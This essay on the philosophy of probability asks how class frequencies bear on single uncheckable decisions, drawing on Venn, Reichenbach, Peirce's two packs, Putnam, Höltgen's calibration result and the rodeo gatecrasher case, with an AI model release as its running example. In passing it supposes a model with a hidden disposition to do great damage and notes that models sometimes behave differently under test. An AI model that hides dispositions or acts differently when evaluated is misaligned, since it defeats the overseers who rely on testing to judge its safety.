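# Reference-class probabilities and decisions about a single case that cannot be checked

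## What "the probability of this case" can mean

People usually learn a probability from a group of similar cases, or judge it from a body of evidence. An insurer counts deaths among men of the same age, and an engineer counts failed pumps. But decisions are often about a single patient, reactor or launch. Philosophers of probability have disagreed since the nineteenth century about what the probability of a single event means, and about whether a number from a group can rightly guide a choice about one of its members. The dispute matters little in practice when there are many cases and mistakes do little harm, because people notice and correct errors. It matters more when nobody can check the single case, before or after, and a mistake would be catastrophic.

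Suppose a company has trained an AI model and must decide whether to release it. An adviser tells the directors that the probability of a catastrophe is 1%. What would make that statement true?

The directors need to know because the number goes straight into a sum. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, gives the usual formula:

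V(A) = Σ p(S) · V(A ∧ S)

Here A is an action, S runs over the possible states of the world, and V(A ∧ S) is the value of taking that action in that state. Suppose releasing a model is worth 1 if all goes well and −1,000 if a catastrophe follows, and holding it back is worth 0. If the probability of catastrophe is 1%, the release has an expected value of 0.99 − 10, or −9.01, and the company should hold the model back. If the probability is 0.01%, the expected value is about 0.9 and the company should release it. The two options are equally good at a probability of 1 in 1,001. Because the release may itself cause the catastrophe, the relevant probability is p(S | A), the probability of the state given the action. Richard Jeffrey proposed using this conditional probability in place of the unconditional one when the state of the world depends on what the agent does.

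The arithmetic is the same whatever p measures. Easwaran points out that Leonard Savage and most decision theorists after him took p to be something like a rational degree of belief, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took it to be a physical probability.

### Three readings of the 1%

The adviser may be reporting a class frequency, which is the share of cases in some group, called the reference class, that have the feature in question. The adviser is then claiming that one in a hundred releases like this one ends in catastrophe, and is wrong if a proper count gives three in a hundred.

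The adviser may instead mean an evidence-relative probability, which is how strongly a stated body of evidence (such as test results and the record of earlier models) supports the claim that a catastrophe will follow. This probability changes when the evidence changes, even if the model stays the same. Timothy Williamson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), distinguishes it from both physical chance and opinion. If scientists suggest a law of nature that does in fact hold, its chance of being true is 1, but the evidence they have so far may still make it unlikely. And people may all be sure of a hypothesis, without good reason, when most of the evidence counts against it.

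A third meaning is single-case chance, a probability that belongs to this one event regardless of what anyone knows about it. The standard example is a radium atom, which has a definite probability of decaying this year.

None of these is the same as the adviser's credence, which is the adviser's actual degree of belief, from 0 to 1. A person can hold a credence of 0.01 for no good reason, and one use of the other notions is to specify what a good reason would be.

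A shuffled pack of cards shows how the readings differ. Once the shuffling stops, the top card either is or is not the ace of spades, and no further event will decide it. Someone who has not looked should still put the probability that it is the ace of spades at 1 in 52. The website Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* uses the example of a coin that has landed but is covered on someone's wrist, and describes the 50% as an expression of the guesser's ignorance rather than a fact about the coin.

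A finished model resembles the pack in that its dispositions are already settled. Training ends with a fixed set of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the model is disposed to respond to any input, apart from the random sampling that many systems use to pick words. What people will do with the model remains open. But if the worry is that the model has a hidden disposition to do great damage under certain conditions, it either has that disposition or does not, and the 1% describes only what people know. More testing may therefore move an evidence-relative 1% towards 0 or 1, as a glimpse of the top card would, whereas inspecting a radium atom cannot improve the forecast of its decay.

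Some philosophers would still speak of a chance here, though David Lewis held that chances strictly between 0 and 1 cannot exist in a deterministic world. Barry Loewer agrees about chances understood as tendencies of one state to cause another, but argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that chances can also attach to starting conditions. Statistical mechanics, for example, combines deterministic laws with a probability distribution over initial states. Loewer's view could support the 1 in 52 chance for the pack, because shuffles follow a stable, well-known pattern. It is harder to say which pattern would supply a chance for the training of a model unlike any before it.

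### From the class to the case

The usual bridge from a class frequency to one case is the statistical syllogism:

- A share p of Fs are G.
- This is an F.
- So the probability that this is G is p.

Unlike in a deduction, both premises can be true even if the thing in question is not G. *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, a paper on the same step, lists insurance pricing, weather forecasting and medical diagnosis among its uses, and treats the conclusion as relative to what the person drawing it knows. On that account, the syllogism starts from a class frequency and ends in an evidence-relative probability, not a single-case chance. It also doesn't explain why the share p should matter to someone who will choose only once, the puzzle Charles Peirce raised in 1878 with two packs of cards.

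The second premise causes the better-known difficulty, the reference class problem, which the English logician John Venn set out in the 1876 edition of *The Logic of Chance*. *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces the passage, in which eight out of ten men aged fifty live eleven years more, and the reader wants to know whether John Smith, aged fifty, will live to sixty-one. The syllogism gives 0.8. Venn then started from the individual and looked for the class. John Smith is a man of fifty, but he is also an Englishman and has tuberculosis. He has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, and the share of men who reach sixty-one differs from class to class.

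Some reference classes are useless for estimating a probability. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups its author with the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest. Two of the four are under seven feet tall, but nobody would conclude that the author's probability of being under seven feet is one half. Other classes are reasonable choices but give different probabilities for the same case.

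Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem in 1949, also proposed the usual answer. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (Thorn, 2019) states it as a rule that one should use the most specific class for which one has a warranted and fairly precise frequency. The rule gives no answer when someone has good figures for two overlapping classes but none for the cases that fall in both. Each added detail also makes the class fit the individual better but leaves fewer cases to count. With enough detail, only the individual is left in the class, and the frequency is 0 or 1. Comparable cases run out quickly for a new AI model. The class of all models ever released is large but consists mostly of much weaker systems, while the class of other models at least as capable as the new one may be empty.

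Perhaps the number needs to be right only over many cases. Predictions are calibrated over a set of events when the predicted probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. Frank Ramsey suggested something close to this when he said that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome generally equals the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* considers the modern version, in which statistical software predicts for a great many individuals at once. It concludes that at this scale, purely statistical tools can efficiently minimise the reference class problem across the whole set, though they cannot solve it for one individual.

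Two forecasters can both be calibrated over a set of cases and still disagree about every case in it. Suppose ten of 1,000 launches fail. A forecaster who gave each launch a 1% chance of failure is calibrated. A second forecaster, who knew in advance which ten would fail and gave those 100% and the rest 0%, is calibrated too. A crew therefore cannot use calibration over the set to decide which forecast to rely on for its own launch.

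### Von Mises, Popper and Lewis

Richard von Mises, the Austrian mathematician who did most to develop the frequency theory, denied that a single case has a probability. On his view, an insurer can speak of the "probability of death" among insured men of forty-one in a given country who do no dangerous work, but the phrase "has no meaning at all for us" when applied to one of those men, however much anyone knows about his health. Von Mises defined probability only for a "collective", an endless sequence of outcomes in which the frequency settles to a limit, and to the same limit in any subsequence that a rule can pick out in advance.

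His critics reply that this ignores the problem rather than solving it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also note that he understated the consequences of his theory. A million men are not an endless sequence either, so on his theory "probability of death" should mean nothing for them or for the insurer. Either way, his position doesn't help the company with the model, because its directors still have to release the model or hold it back even if the adviser's 1% is meaningless.

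Karl Popper proposed in 1957 that a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of a whole experimental set-up. On this view, a particular radium atom can have a probability of one half of decaying within 1,600 years. Popper first explained the tendency by the frequencies the set-up would produce if repeated endlessly. In later work he attributed it to the particular situation.

Lewis asked what a chance, if there is one, should do to belief. His answer of 1980, the Principal Principle, sets credence equal to known chance:

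C(A | ch(A) = x) = x

At the start of inquiry, a rational person's credence in an event should equal its chance, if they know that chance. If all they know about a coin toss is that the chance of heads is one half, their credence in heads should be one half. The principle applies at the start of inquiry to exclude what Lewis called inadmissible evidence, which bears on the outcome without bearing on the chance. For example, a person who has already seen the coin land heads should not keep a credence of one half.

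If the company knew that this release had a 1% chance of catastrophe, the principle would tell the directors exactly how confident to be. But suppose that the model's dispositions and its circumstances already settle the matter, as the shuffle settles the top card. Then the chance is 0 or 1, and the credence works out as

C(A) = 1 × C(ch(A) = 1) + 0 × C(ch(A) = 0) = C(ch(A) = 1).

So the directors' credence in a catastrophe should equal their credence that a catastrophe is already certain. This equality doesn't fix the value of either credence, which they have to get from the evidence.

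A principle parallel to Lewis's replaces chance with frequency, so that if the frequency of A in a suitable reference class is x, one should believe A to degree x. The whole difficulty is deciding which class is suitable. Anyone who knows that John Smith is consumptive has information that overrides the figure for men of fifty, much as seeing how a coin landed overrides its chance of landing heads, but the principle includes no rule for identifying such information.

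### Hájek's argument

Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability informative enough to guide anyone. Philosophers had long treated it as a fault of the frequency theory, and often as a fatal one. In his view, versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations each have their own reference class problem. Other versions seem to avoid it, but he called these "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why probability should guide belief or action.

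The classical interpretation, which divides probability equally among the possibilities, shows the general pattern that an event's probability depends on how the event is described. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less. Dividing probability equally over length gives 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of up to one square foot, and a side of half a foot means a face of a quarter of a square foot, so dividing it equally over area gives 1/4. Dividing it equally over volume gives 1/8.

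Logical probability measures how far the evidence supports a claim. Rudolf Carnap, its most systematic exponent, required people to use all their evidence, but this does not clearly settle which reference class to use. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, writes that the right class for a person's lifespan is intuitively the one that all the relevant evidence determines, but that it is unclear which evidence is relevant without an appeal to probabilities. A propensity theory based on repeatable conditions needs a rule for which conditions count as a repetition. A subjectivist can avoid the difficulty by requiring only that a person's credences obey the probability axioms and change with new evidence in the standard way, but that permits beliefs most people would call crazy. On such a view, an adviser who says 1% and an adviser who says 60% may both be perfectly rational,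 so their advice does not help the company decide which figure to use.

Hájek divides the problem in two. The metaphysical part is what *the* probability is that John Smith reaches sixty-one. Textbooks start from unconditional probability and define conditional probability as a ratio, P(A | B) = P(A ∧ B) / P(B). Hájek starts from conditional probability, so a probability always has two terms, the event and the condition. On this view, John Smith has one probability of reaching sixty-one given that he is a man of fifty, and another given that he is a consumptive Englishman of fifty. The two can differ without conflicting, just as his distances from London and Madrid can, so the question of which one is *the* probability no longer arises.

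Easwaran disputes part of this. He agrees that an actual frequency is essentially conditional, since it is always a share of something. For the other interpretations, he argues that the background a probability needs is often not the kind of thing one can conditionalise on, so some probabilities could be unconditional. If he is right, Hájek's remedy works better for class frequencies than for chances and degrees of belief.

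The disagreement makes little difference to the directors, because the epistemological half of the problem remains, as Hájek concedes. Someone who has to act must still choose one conditional probability to act on. The adviser's 1% may be the probability of catastrophe given that the model passed its tests, or given that it passed them and the company will monitor how customers use it, or given that models sometimes behave differently under test. Each of these probabilities can be correct, because each is conditional on different information. "Use everything you know" is sound advice, and an actuary can go some way towards following it for John Smith, but everything known about a new kind of model defines a class with no other members.

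### How a case can escape checking

A case is unverifiable if nobody can test its probability, either by running trials beforehand or by observing the outcome afterwards. A case can be unverifiable for several reasons, which need different remedies.

There may be no trials beforehand. A factory can run a thousand pumps until they fail, but nobody can hold the same election a thousand times, or release the same model into a thousand copies of the world and count the disasters. Laboratory tests and tests on parts of the system are trials of something else, so we need an argument that their results apply to the case itself.

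The outcome may also not settle which probability was right. Suppose one adviser put the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 10%, and the company releases the model without a catastrophe. The first adviser gave that result a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90, so it favours the first by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take 32 such releases in a row, all independent and with the same probability of catastrophe, which again raises the question of what belongs in the class. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, favouring the second adviser by 10 to 1, but it would not prove the first one wrong, because events with a probability of 1% do happen. Donald Gillies objects to single-case propensities on these grounds, calling statements about them untestable and so "metaphysical rather than scientific".

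Finally, the worst outcome may leave no observers. Subjectivists often measure a person's credence in an event by the price at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man in Britain placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. He could never have collected, so we can learn little about what anyone believes from the price of such a bet. Calibration fails in a similar way. Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction this century a probability of 1% and another gives it 50%. If anyone is alive next century to score the forecasts, the 1% forecast will score better, whether or not it was the better estimate.

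The deaths and survivals of other men serve as trials for John Smith's case, but his own death or survival cannot show whether 0.8 was the right number for him. The release of a new model has the same problem and also lacks full trials. If the catastrophe in question is human extinction, nobody would be left to record it.

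## Peirce's two packs of cards: one draw that cannot be repeated

The American logician Charles Peirce set out the puzzle in *The Doctrine of Chances*, which *Popular Science Monthly* published in March 1878. A man must draw one card from either of two packs, and he cannot draw again. One pack has 25 red cards and 1 black, and the other has 25 black and 1 red. A red card will bring him eternal felicity and a black card everlasting woe.

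The class frequency of red cards is 25/26 in the first (red) pack and 1/26 in the second (black) pack. Peirce wrote that it would be folly to deny that the man should choose the red pack. Nobody disputes the numbers or the choice, but it is hard to explain how a fact about 26 cards can justify a decision about one of them.

### Why Peirce found the choice hard to justify

In the essay, which *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923) reprints in full, Peirce treats probability as a property of a type of inference. Inferences of the type "this card comes from the red pack, so it is red" reach a true conclusion 25 times out of 26. In general, the probability that B is true if A is true equals the number of times both are true divided by the number of times A is true. Peirce argued that a high probability differs from a low one only in how often the inference succeeds when people make it many times. When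 someone makes it once, the conclusion is either true or false, and nothing about that one result corresponds to 25/26.

Suppose the man chooses the red pack and draws the black card. He can say that he acted reasonably, but in Peirce's view that would only show that his reason was worthless. If he draws a red card, he cannot credit his reasoning either, because he cannot say that the other pack would have given him a black one. Peirce held that "if A, then B" is true only when events like B regularly follow events like A, and this draw has no parallel in the man's existence. He concluded that there is no sense in reasoning about an isolated case. Von Mises later accepted much the same conclusion about a single insured man. But Peirce was not satisfied with this conclusion, because he was sure that the red pack was the right choice.

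The difficulty remains over a longer series of choices. A person takes a finite number of risks in a lifetime, so the overall result may still depart from the probabilities. Peirce thought that a lifetime differs from the single draw only in degree. Even an immortal gambler would be no better off, as Peirce showed with the martingale, a betting system in which the gambler stakes $1 and doubles the stake after every loss. If he loses $1, $2 and $4, then wins $8, he is $1 ahead. But if he plays for long enough, a losing run will exhaust his money. Peirce added that every insurance company will eventually fail in the same way, however good its expected returns, because the usual calculation of those returns leaves out the loss that ends the business.

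### The unlimited community

Peirce argued that "logic is rooted in the social principle." A logical person's interests cannot stop at his own fate but must extend to an unlimited community, including every race of beings with whom people could have intellectual contact. Across all the community's draws, those who choose the red pack will receive felicity about 25 times in 26. A man who cares equally about all of them therefore has a reason to follow the rule of choosing the red pack.

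Peirce did not require everyone to be that selfless. A soldier who runs at a wall may expect to die and still act sensibly, because he identifies with his regiment and knows that it will take the fort. The man with the cards may care only about himself, but he can recognise that someone who cared about all such cases would choose the red pack, and he can copy that choice. Peirce listed three sentiments that logic needs: interest in an indefinite community, recognition that this interest could become supreme, and hope that intellectual activity will continue without limit.

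Peirce's hope offers little support when the danger is to the community itself. He admitted there was no reason to think the human race would last for ever, but held that hoping it would was enough. But if a black card means the end of the human race, drawing one removes the later human cases in which the frequency was supposed to appear.

Peirce was still revising the theory in *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903), where he considered a lady who is afraid to board a steamer. He thought it a good argument to tell her that only one passage in thousands seriously harms a passenger, but a serious error to say that the doctrine of chances teaches what is wise in her individual case. He also showed that a proportion in an endless series can depend on the order of its members. In the usual order, one whole number in three is divisible by 3, but he arranged the same numbers so that three in every five are.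 An unlimited community therefore gives a definite frequency only if its cases come in a definite order.

In *Notes on the Doctrine of Chances* (1978), Peirce comments on his 1878 article after rereading it a generation later. He kept his claims about selfishness and the single event, but called his definition of probability "manifestly wrong". Probability relates to the future, and a count of actual throws cannot define it for a die that someone might dissolve in nitric acid after one throw. He now took probability to be the ratio that *would* appear in an endless run. This change lets a die that nobody will throw again have a probability, but it makes the puzzle harder for the man with the cards, because his reason for choosing the red pack would now depend on draws that may never be made.

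### Posits and the short run

Reichenbach also held a frequency theory, in which "the probability from A to B is p" was shorthand for a statement about sequences of events. He proposed that people deal with single cases by making posits, which are statements they treat as true in order to act, without claiming to know them. A gambler does much the same when he treats one horse as the winner. The man with the cards posits "this card will be red", and the frequency of 25/26 measures how good the posit is.

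The argument for such posits is that a person who always posits the more frequent result will be right more often than one who does not. This assumes many posits, but the man with the cards makes only one and needs it to be right. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2008) also report the criticism that posits make Reichenbach's frequency theory yield predictions that no observation could refute. They find a second kind of posit in his work, which under particular circumstances amounts to a rule Bayesians use to revise their degrees of belief when new evidence is itself uncertain. Using it means relying on degrees of belief as well as frequencies.

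The American philosopher Wesley Salmon revived interest in the problem with *The Short Run* (1955). He argued that the whole significance of probability theory depends on solving it, since otherwise nobody can say why knowing a probability should help with a practical decision. He assumed that long-run probabilities were known and looked for a rule that would justify applying them to a short run.

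For a run of one draw, such a rule would have to predict that the share of red cards will be close to 25/26. The actual share will be either 1, which differs from the prediction by only 1/26, or 0, which differs by 25/26. Trusting the rule in this run therefore means trusting that the card will be red, which is what the man wanted a reason to believe. The rule succeeds in most runs of one draw, but he faces only one. Salmon's approach is more useful to an insurer with ten thousand policies, who can tolerate a small error in the total.

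### Putnam's lone chooser

Hilary Putnam, a Harvard philosopher, thought that Peirce had found a deep problem and given an unbelievable answer to it. *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics* describes someone who is old or otherwise near death and makes the choice with no more gambles to come. For readers troubled by immortality, Putnam replaces felicity and woe with an easy death and a hard one. The person surely chooses the better pack to avoid torture, and hardly thinks about a rule that benefits rational investigators in general.

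Putnam argues from the example that long-run success cannot be the only reason to be reasonable. If it were, a selfish person's reason to be reasonable would shrink sharply as death approached, yet someone with an hour to live has as much reason to choose the red pack as someone with fifty years. Answering that red is more likely this time does not help, because the question was why anyone should expect what is likely. Putnam therefore accepts a primitive obligation to be reasonable that does not derive from the long run or from concern for others. He borrows Wittgenstein's image of a spade turned by bedrock to illustrate that explanation stops at some point, though he adds that no belief is immune from criticism for ever.

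In *Peirce's Puzzle and Logical Sentiment*, Cheng replies that Putnam misread Peirce and that logical sentiment is separate from both altruism and personal interest. The 1878 text gives Cheng some support, since Peirce allowed the man to imitate a selfless reasoner without becoming one. This reading weakens the charge that Peirce made every card player an altruist, but it does not explain why someone with one draw should copy a reasoner who cares about millions of draws.

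Putnam's account gives the right answer at the end of life, where the frequency theories have difficulty. But a primitive obligation to act on the probabilities does not settle harder questions, such as which probability to use when several reference classes give different figures, or how large a benefit would justify a small probability of disaster.

### The Bayesian answer

Bayesians treat probabilities as credences and require a rational person's credences to obey the probability axioms. They can answer without mentioning any other draw. Let F be the value of felicity and W the value of woe, and let the man's credence in drawing red match the share of red cards in the pack he chooses. Then

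V(red pack) − V(black pack) = (25/26 − 1/26) · (F − W) = (24/26) · (F − W).

The difference is positive whenever he prefers felicity to woe. His preference for the red pack takes account of both outcomes, each weighted by how strongly he expects it. The values must be finite, because the sum of an infinite F and an infinitely negative W is undefined. Putnam's easy and hard deaths avoid this problem.

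But the probability axioms do not require the man's credence to match the pack. He could have credence 1/26 in drawing red from the red pack and 25/26 in drawing black, which still add up to 1. If he also reversed the figures for the other pack, then by the same formula he should choose the black pack. To rule this out, the Bayesian has to add a principle that connects credences with known chances or frequencies, such as Lewis's, or a rule that assigns the 26 cards equal credence when no evidence favours any of them. Either addition is very plausible, but also close to what Putnam called bedrock, since it amounts to holding that someone should expect red because most of the cards are red.

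A common defence of the axioms uses a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A clever opponent could sell one to anyone whose credences break the axioms. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, warns against using the threat of such an opponent to force people to comply. The threat is especially remote for someone who will draw one card and never bet again.

Bayesians also need assumptions about preferences. John von Neumann proved that if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, someone else can make sense of every bet the person accepts by assigning utilities (numerical values) to the outcomes. One axiom is that if x is not preferable to y, and y is not preferable to z, then x is not preferable to z. Putnam offers a counterexample. A person prefers a life of pleasure with a responsive lover (x) to the same life with an unresponsive one (y), but cannot compare either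 with a religious life of self-denial (z). This violates the axiom because x is not preferable to z, and z is not preferable to y, yet x is preferable to y.

The usual objection is that this person would let someone replace x with z and then z with y, and so would end up worse off through steps that each seemed acceptable. Putnam replies that a choice between ways of life has value partly because the person makes it, so the person need not accept a substitution made by someone else. His counterexample does not affect the case of the two packs, because the man can easily rank the two outcomes. It matters more when a decision weighs many different benefits against a loss that is hard to compare with them.

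The two packs are also easier than most decisions because both choices have the same two possible outcomes. The man only needs to know which outcome is better and which pack makes it more likely, not how much better it is. The company deciding whether to release its AI model must compare a 1% probability of catastrophe and a 99% probability of some benefit with the result of holding the model back. Two directors can agree about the 1% and that a catastrophe would be worse than success, but still disagree about the release because they disagree about how much worse. The obvious answer to Peirce's puzzle therefore supports choosing the better chance of the same prize, but it gives much less support to multiplying 1% by a loss of 1,000 and acting on the product.

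### One choice in a lifetime of choices

Someone might defend that multiplication by treating the draw as one of many choices, of different kinds, that a person makes in a lifetime. Suppose a person makes 1,000 independent decisions, each with a 0.6 probability of gaining 1 and a 0.4 probability of losing 1. The expected total is 200 and the standard deviation is about 31, so the total will almost certainly fall between 100 and 300. A person who maximises expected value in each choice can therefore be fairly sure of doing well overall.

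If one more decision will gain or lose a million, the other thousand hardly affect the total, which will be close to plus or minus a million. The argument from a varied life therefore assumes that no single stake outweighs the others, as everlasting woe would, and that the person survives to make the remaining choices, which a fatal loss would prevent. A regulator who decides many similar cases can rely on this argument more than a company deciding one can, but only if the regulator's losses are comparable in size and none of them ends the series.

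### Höltgen's calibration result

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives the argument from many choices an exact form that needs no infinite sequence. Consider d events. Let yᵢ be 1 if event i happens and 0 if it does not, and let pᵢ be the prediction for it. In these terms, calibration means that

Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ.

Each event also has two utilities, uᵢ(1) if it happens and uᵢ(0) if it does not. For any value v, let H be the set of events with utility v if they happen, and N the set with utility v if they do not. Höltgen requires the predictions to be calibrated on H and on N, for every v.

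Under this condition, the sum of the expected utilities equals the utility that the person actually receives. The proof takes two steps:

Σ [yᵢ · uᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ) · uᵢ(0)]
= Σᵥ v · [Σ_H yᵢ + Σ_N (1 − yᵢ)]
= Σᵥ v · [Σ_H pᵢ + Σ_N (1 − pᵢ)].

The first step groups the results by their value. The second uses calibration on H and N to replace outcomes with predictions. Putting the terms back in their original order gives Σ [pᵢ · uᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ) · uᵢ(0)], the sum of the expected utilities.

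Höltgen illustrates the result with an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day has a utility of −1, getting caught in the rain without one has a utility of −3, and the other two outcomes have a utility of 0. If the probability of rain is p, the expected utility is p − 1 with the umbrella and −3p without it, so the umbrella is worth carrying when p is above 0.25. Suppose ten days have a forecast of 0.2 and it rains on two of them, while another ten have a forecast of 0.7 and it rains on seven. Someone who follows this rule leaves the umbrella at home on the first ten days and carries it on the others. The expected total, which can be calculated without knowing which days will be wet, is 10 × (−0.6) + 10 × (−0.3) = −9. The actual total is 2 × (−3) + 3 × (−1), also −9.

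For Höltgen, this explains why maximising expected utility is a good policy for someone who wants the highest total. If the predictions for two policies both meet the condition, the policy with the higher expected total will also have the higher actual total. The condition is much harder to meet when someone wants to compare every possible combination of decisions, of which there are 2ᵈ for d choices between two options. Meeting it for all of them would require perfect foresight, with pᵢ = yᵢ in each case.

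### A set with one member

If d is 1, the definition of calibration reduces to p₁ = y₁. Since y₁ is either 0 or 1, only a prediction of 0 or 1 can be calibrated on a set with one member. The prediction of 25/26 for red is off by 1/26 if the card is red and by 25/26 if it is black. Höltgen notes that a single prediction close to 0 or 1 can be approximately calibrated. The prediction of 25/26 will be if the card is red, but the man can learn this only by turning the card over.

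The same problem affects any loss that has no equal, even if the company makes thousands of other decisions. Suppose that nothing else the company will face is as bad as the catastrophe, with its value of −1,000 against 1 for a successful release. Höltgen's condition applies at each level of utility, so the catastrophe is the only member of its set. If the company's predictions for all its other decisions meet the condition among themselves, they cannot cancel the error from the release, and the expected total will be wrong by |y − p| × 1,001. With a prediction of 1%, the error is about 10 if there is no catastrophe and about 991 if there is one.

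Real predictions are never exactly calibrated, and Höltgen's appendices relax the condition in several ways, first by allowing approximate calibration. If the total is to be correct to within ε, the error on each set may be at most ε / (2vn), where n is the number of different utility values and the scale has been shifted to make every v positive. The permitted error therefore shrinks as the range of stakes widens. To keep the release's error in the total within 1, the prediction must be within 1/1,001 of the outcome. A prediction of 0.05% meets this standard if there is no catastrophe, but if there is one, the error in the total is about 1,000. The directors therefore can't know whether their prediction is close enough without knowing what will happen.

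Another appendix groups losses that are only roughly equal. If each group covers a range of utilities no wider than δ, the total for d predictions is correct to within δ × d. Grouping the catastrophe of −1,000 with a setback of −100 requires a range of 900. Over twenty decisions, the total could then be wrong by up to 18,000, which is 18 times the catastrophic loss and makes the guarantee useless.

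Höltgen also considers imprecise probabilities, in the form of intervals, which are calibrated on a set if the number of events that happen lies between the sums of their lower and upper limits. On a set with one member, an interval from 0.5% to 2% is not calibrated whatever happens, because it contains neither 0 nor 1. An interval from 0 to 2% is calibrated if there is no catastrophe. Only the interval from 0 to 1 is certain to be calibrated, and it gives the directors no useful information. Höltgen proposes that cautious people could choose by the lowest utility that their intervals allow. His printed formula for the lowest utility uses the lower probability, but when the event is the worse outcome, as a catastrophe is, it should use the upper probability.

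The red pack may still be a good choice, but this removes one justification for weighing a unique catastrophe by its expected value, which is that the expected total will match the actual total over the whole set of decisions. Höltgen largely accepts this. He thinks calibration is too much to hope for on a few very serious decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, and suggests that caution may be more sensible there than in everyday choices.

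Höltgen still sees a weak reason to rely on a single prediction if the method behind it has a good record. Suppose a method's predictions are wrong by 0.2 on average, in the same direction, over a large population of cases. He shows that the average error would look smaller than 0.05 in at most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 cases, and in at most about 0.4% of samples of 500. The actual shares are lower. A good record is therefore evidence that the method is calibrated over the population, and he argues that some of this support extends to the next case. But going from "most samples are like this" to "this sample is probably like this" is the same kind of inference as going from "25 of the 26 cards are red" to "the next card is probably red". It also requires the cases in the record and the new case to be fair samples from the same population. Records of forecasts about weaker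 AI models may not meet that requirement for a stronger one.

### What the case grants

The man in Peirce's example knows what each pack contains and can assume that the shuffle is fair, two facts that people deciding real cases seldom have. Other people could even check both before he draws, by counting the cards and dealing many practice hands. His own draw cannot show whether 25/26 was right, but the pack's contents and the fair shuffle support that number.

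Peirce knew that a thorough shuffle is itself an assumption. In the same article, he reported that a friend who played whist had counted the spades in 165 of his own hands. Peirce said a thorough shuffle should have produced 85 hands with three or four spades, but his friend had 94. Peirce blamed the shuffling, because cards gathered up in sets of the same suit stay partly together when shuffled. But the exact expectation is nearer 87, and a perfect shuffle would give 94 or more such hands about one time in seven, so 165 hands were too few to settle whether the players had shuffled an ordinary pack properly.

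In Peirce's example, the share of red cards in each pack is known, but nobody knows what share of models like the directors' would cause a catastrophe. Their model also wasn't picked at random, since its developers chose how to train it and which version to keep. Even where good counts exist, as with how long fifty-year-old men live, each man belongs to several groups with different survival rates, as if his card had come from two packs with different shares of red.

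## The rodeo gatecrasher: one person in several classes

Courts face a version of Peirce's puzzle when the only evidence about a person is a count of other people. Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid for admission. The organisers sue one spectator, A, for the price of admission. They issued no tickets, and no witness can say whether A paid or climbed over the fence. A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show only that a claim is more probable than not, and the probability that A did not pay is 0.501.

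Cohen thought it plainly unjust for A to lose. If a probability of 0.501 were enough against A, it would also be enough against each of the other 999 people, and the organisers could collect 1,000 fees although 499 people had already paid. When Cohen returned to the example, he had the management pick its defendant at random from the seats. This makes the case much like a draw from one of Peirce's packs, except that nobody can ever check whether the person drawn had paid.

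Cohen blamed the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, which means that one side's case can improve only if the other's gets worse. He proposed that legal proof uses a different kind of probability, which measures the strength of each side's case separately. Both the organisers and A could then have weak cases. But one can also keep ordinary probability and doubt that the figure for the whole crowd is the right one for A, who belongs to other groups too.

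### Alfred's three probabilities

The philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger made this doubt explicit in her version of the case, which Aaron Roth and Alexander Williams Tolbert quote in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. Only 10 of the 1,000 people at her rodeo paid. Ten were boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three were Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout. The probability that he did not pay is 0.99 if we count him with the whole crowd, 0.10 with the scouts and 0.33 with the Canadians.

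Taken together, the counts show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people, but only ten paid. One payer must therefore belong to both groups, and Alfred is the only person who does. So the probability that he did not pay is 0, although none of the three class frequencies alone makes it nearly certain that he paid. Roth and Tolbert do not mention this, and present the case as one that the data cannot settle because there are no figures for Canadian scouts.

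The example works as intended if a few more people paid. Suppose 20 did and everything else stays the same. The figure for the whole crowd becomes 0.98, and the other two remain 0.10 and 0.33. These figures are possible whether or not Alfred paid. If he did, ten of the payers were neither scouts nor Canadians, and if he did not, nine were. All three figures are correct conditional probabilities, but we still face the half of the problem that Hájek conceded, which is how to choose the one to act on.

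### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. It rules out the 0.98, because the scouts and the Canadians are both smaller groups within the crowd. A real case shows why the rule is sensible. The historian John Hope Franklin was a member of the Cosmos Club in Washington, where most of the attendants were black and few of the members were. A woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat, though he was not wearing the uniform that all the attendants wore. If she had considered the narrower class of black men at the club without a uniform, she would not have taken him for an attendant.

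The rule does not settle the choice between 0.10 and 0.33, however, because those two classes only overlap. Reichenbach advised forming no judgement about the probability in such cases. Thorn considers this too cautious. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, he suggests that when two overlapping classes have frequencies of 0.4 and 0.6 and nothing else is known, it seems reasonable to conclude that the probability lies between them. By the same reasoning, the probability that Alfred did not pay would lie between 0.10 and 0.33.

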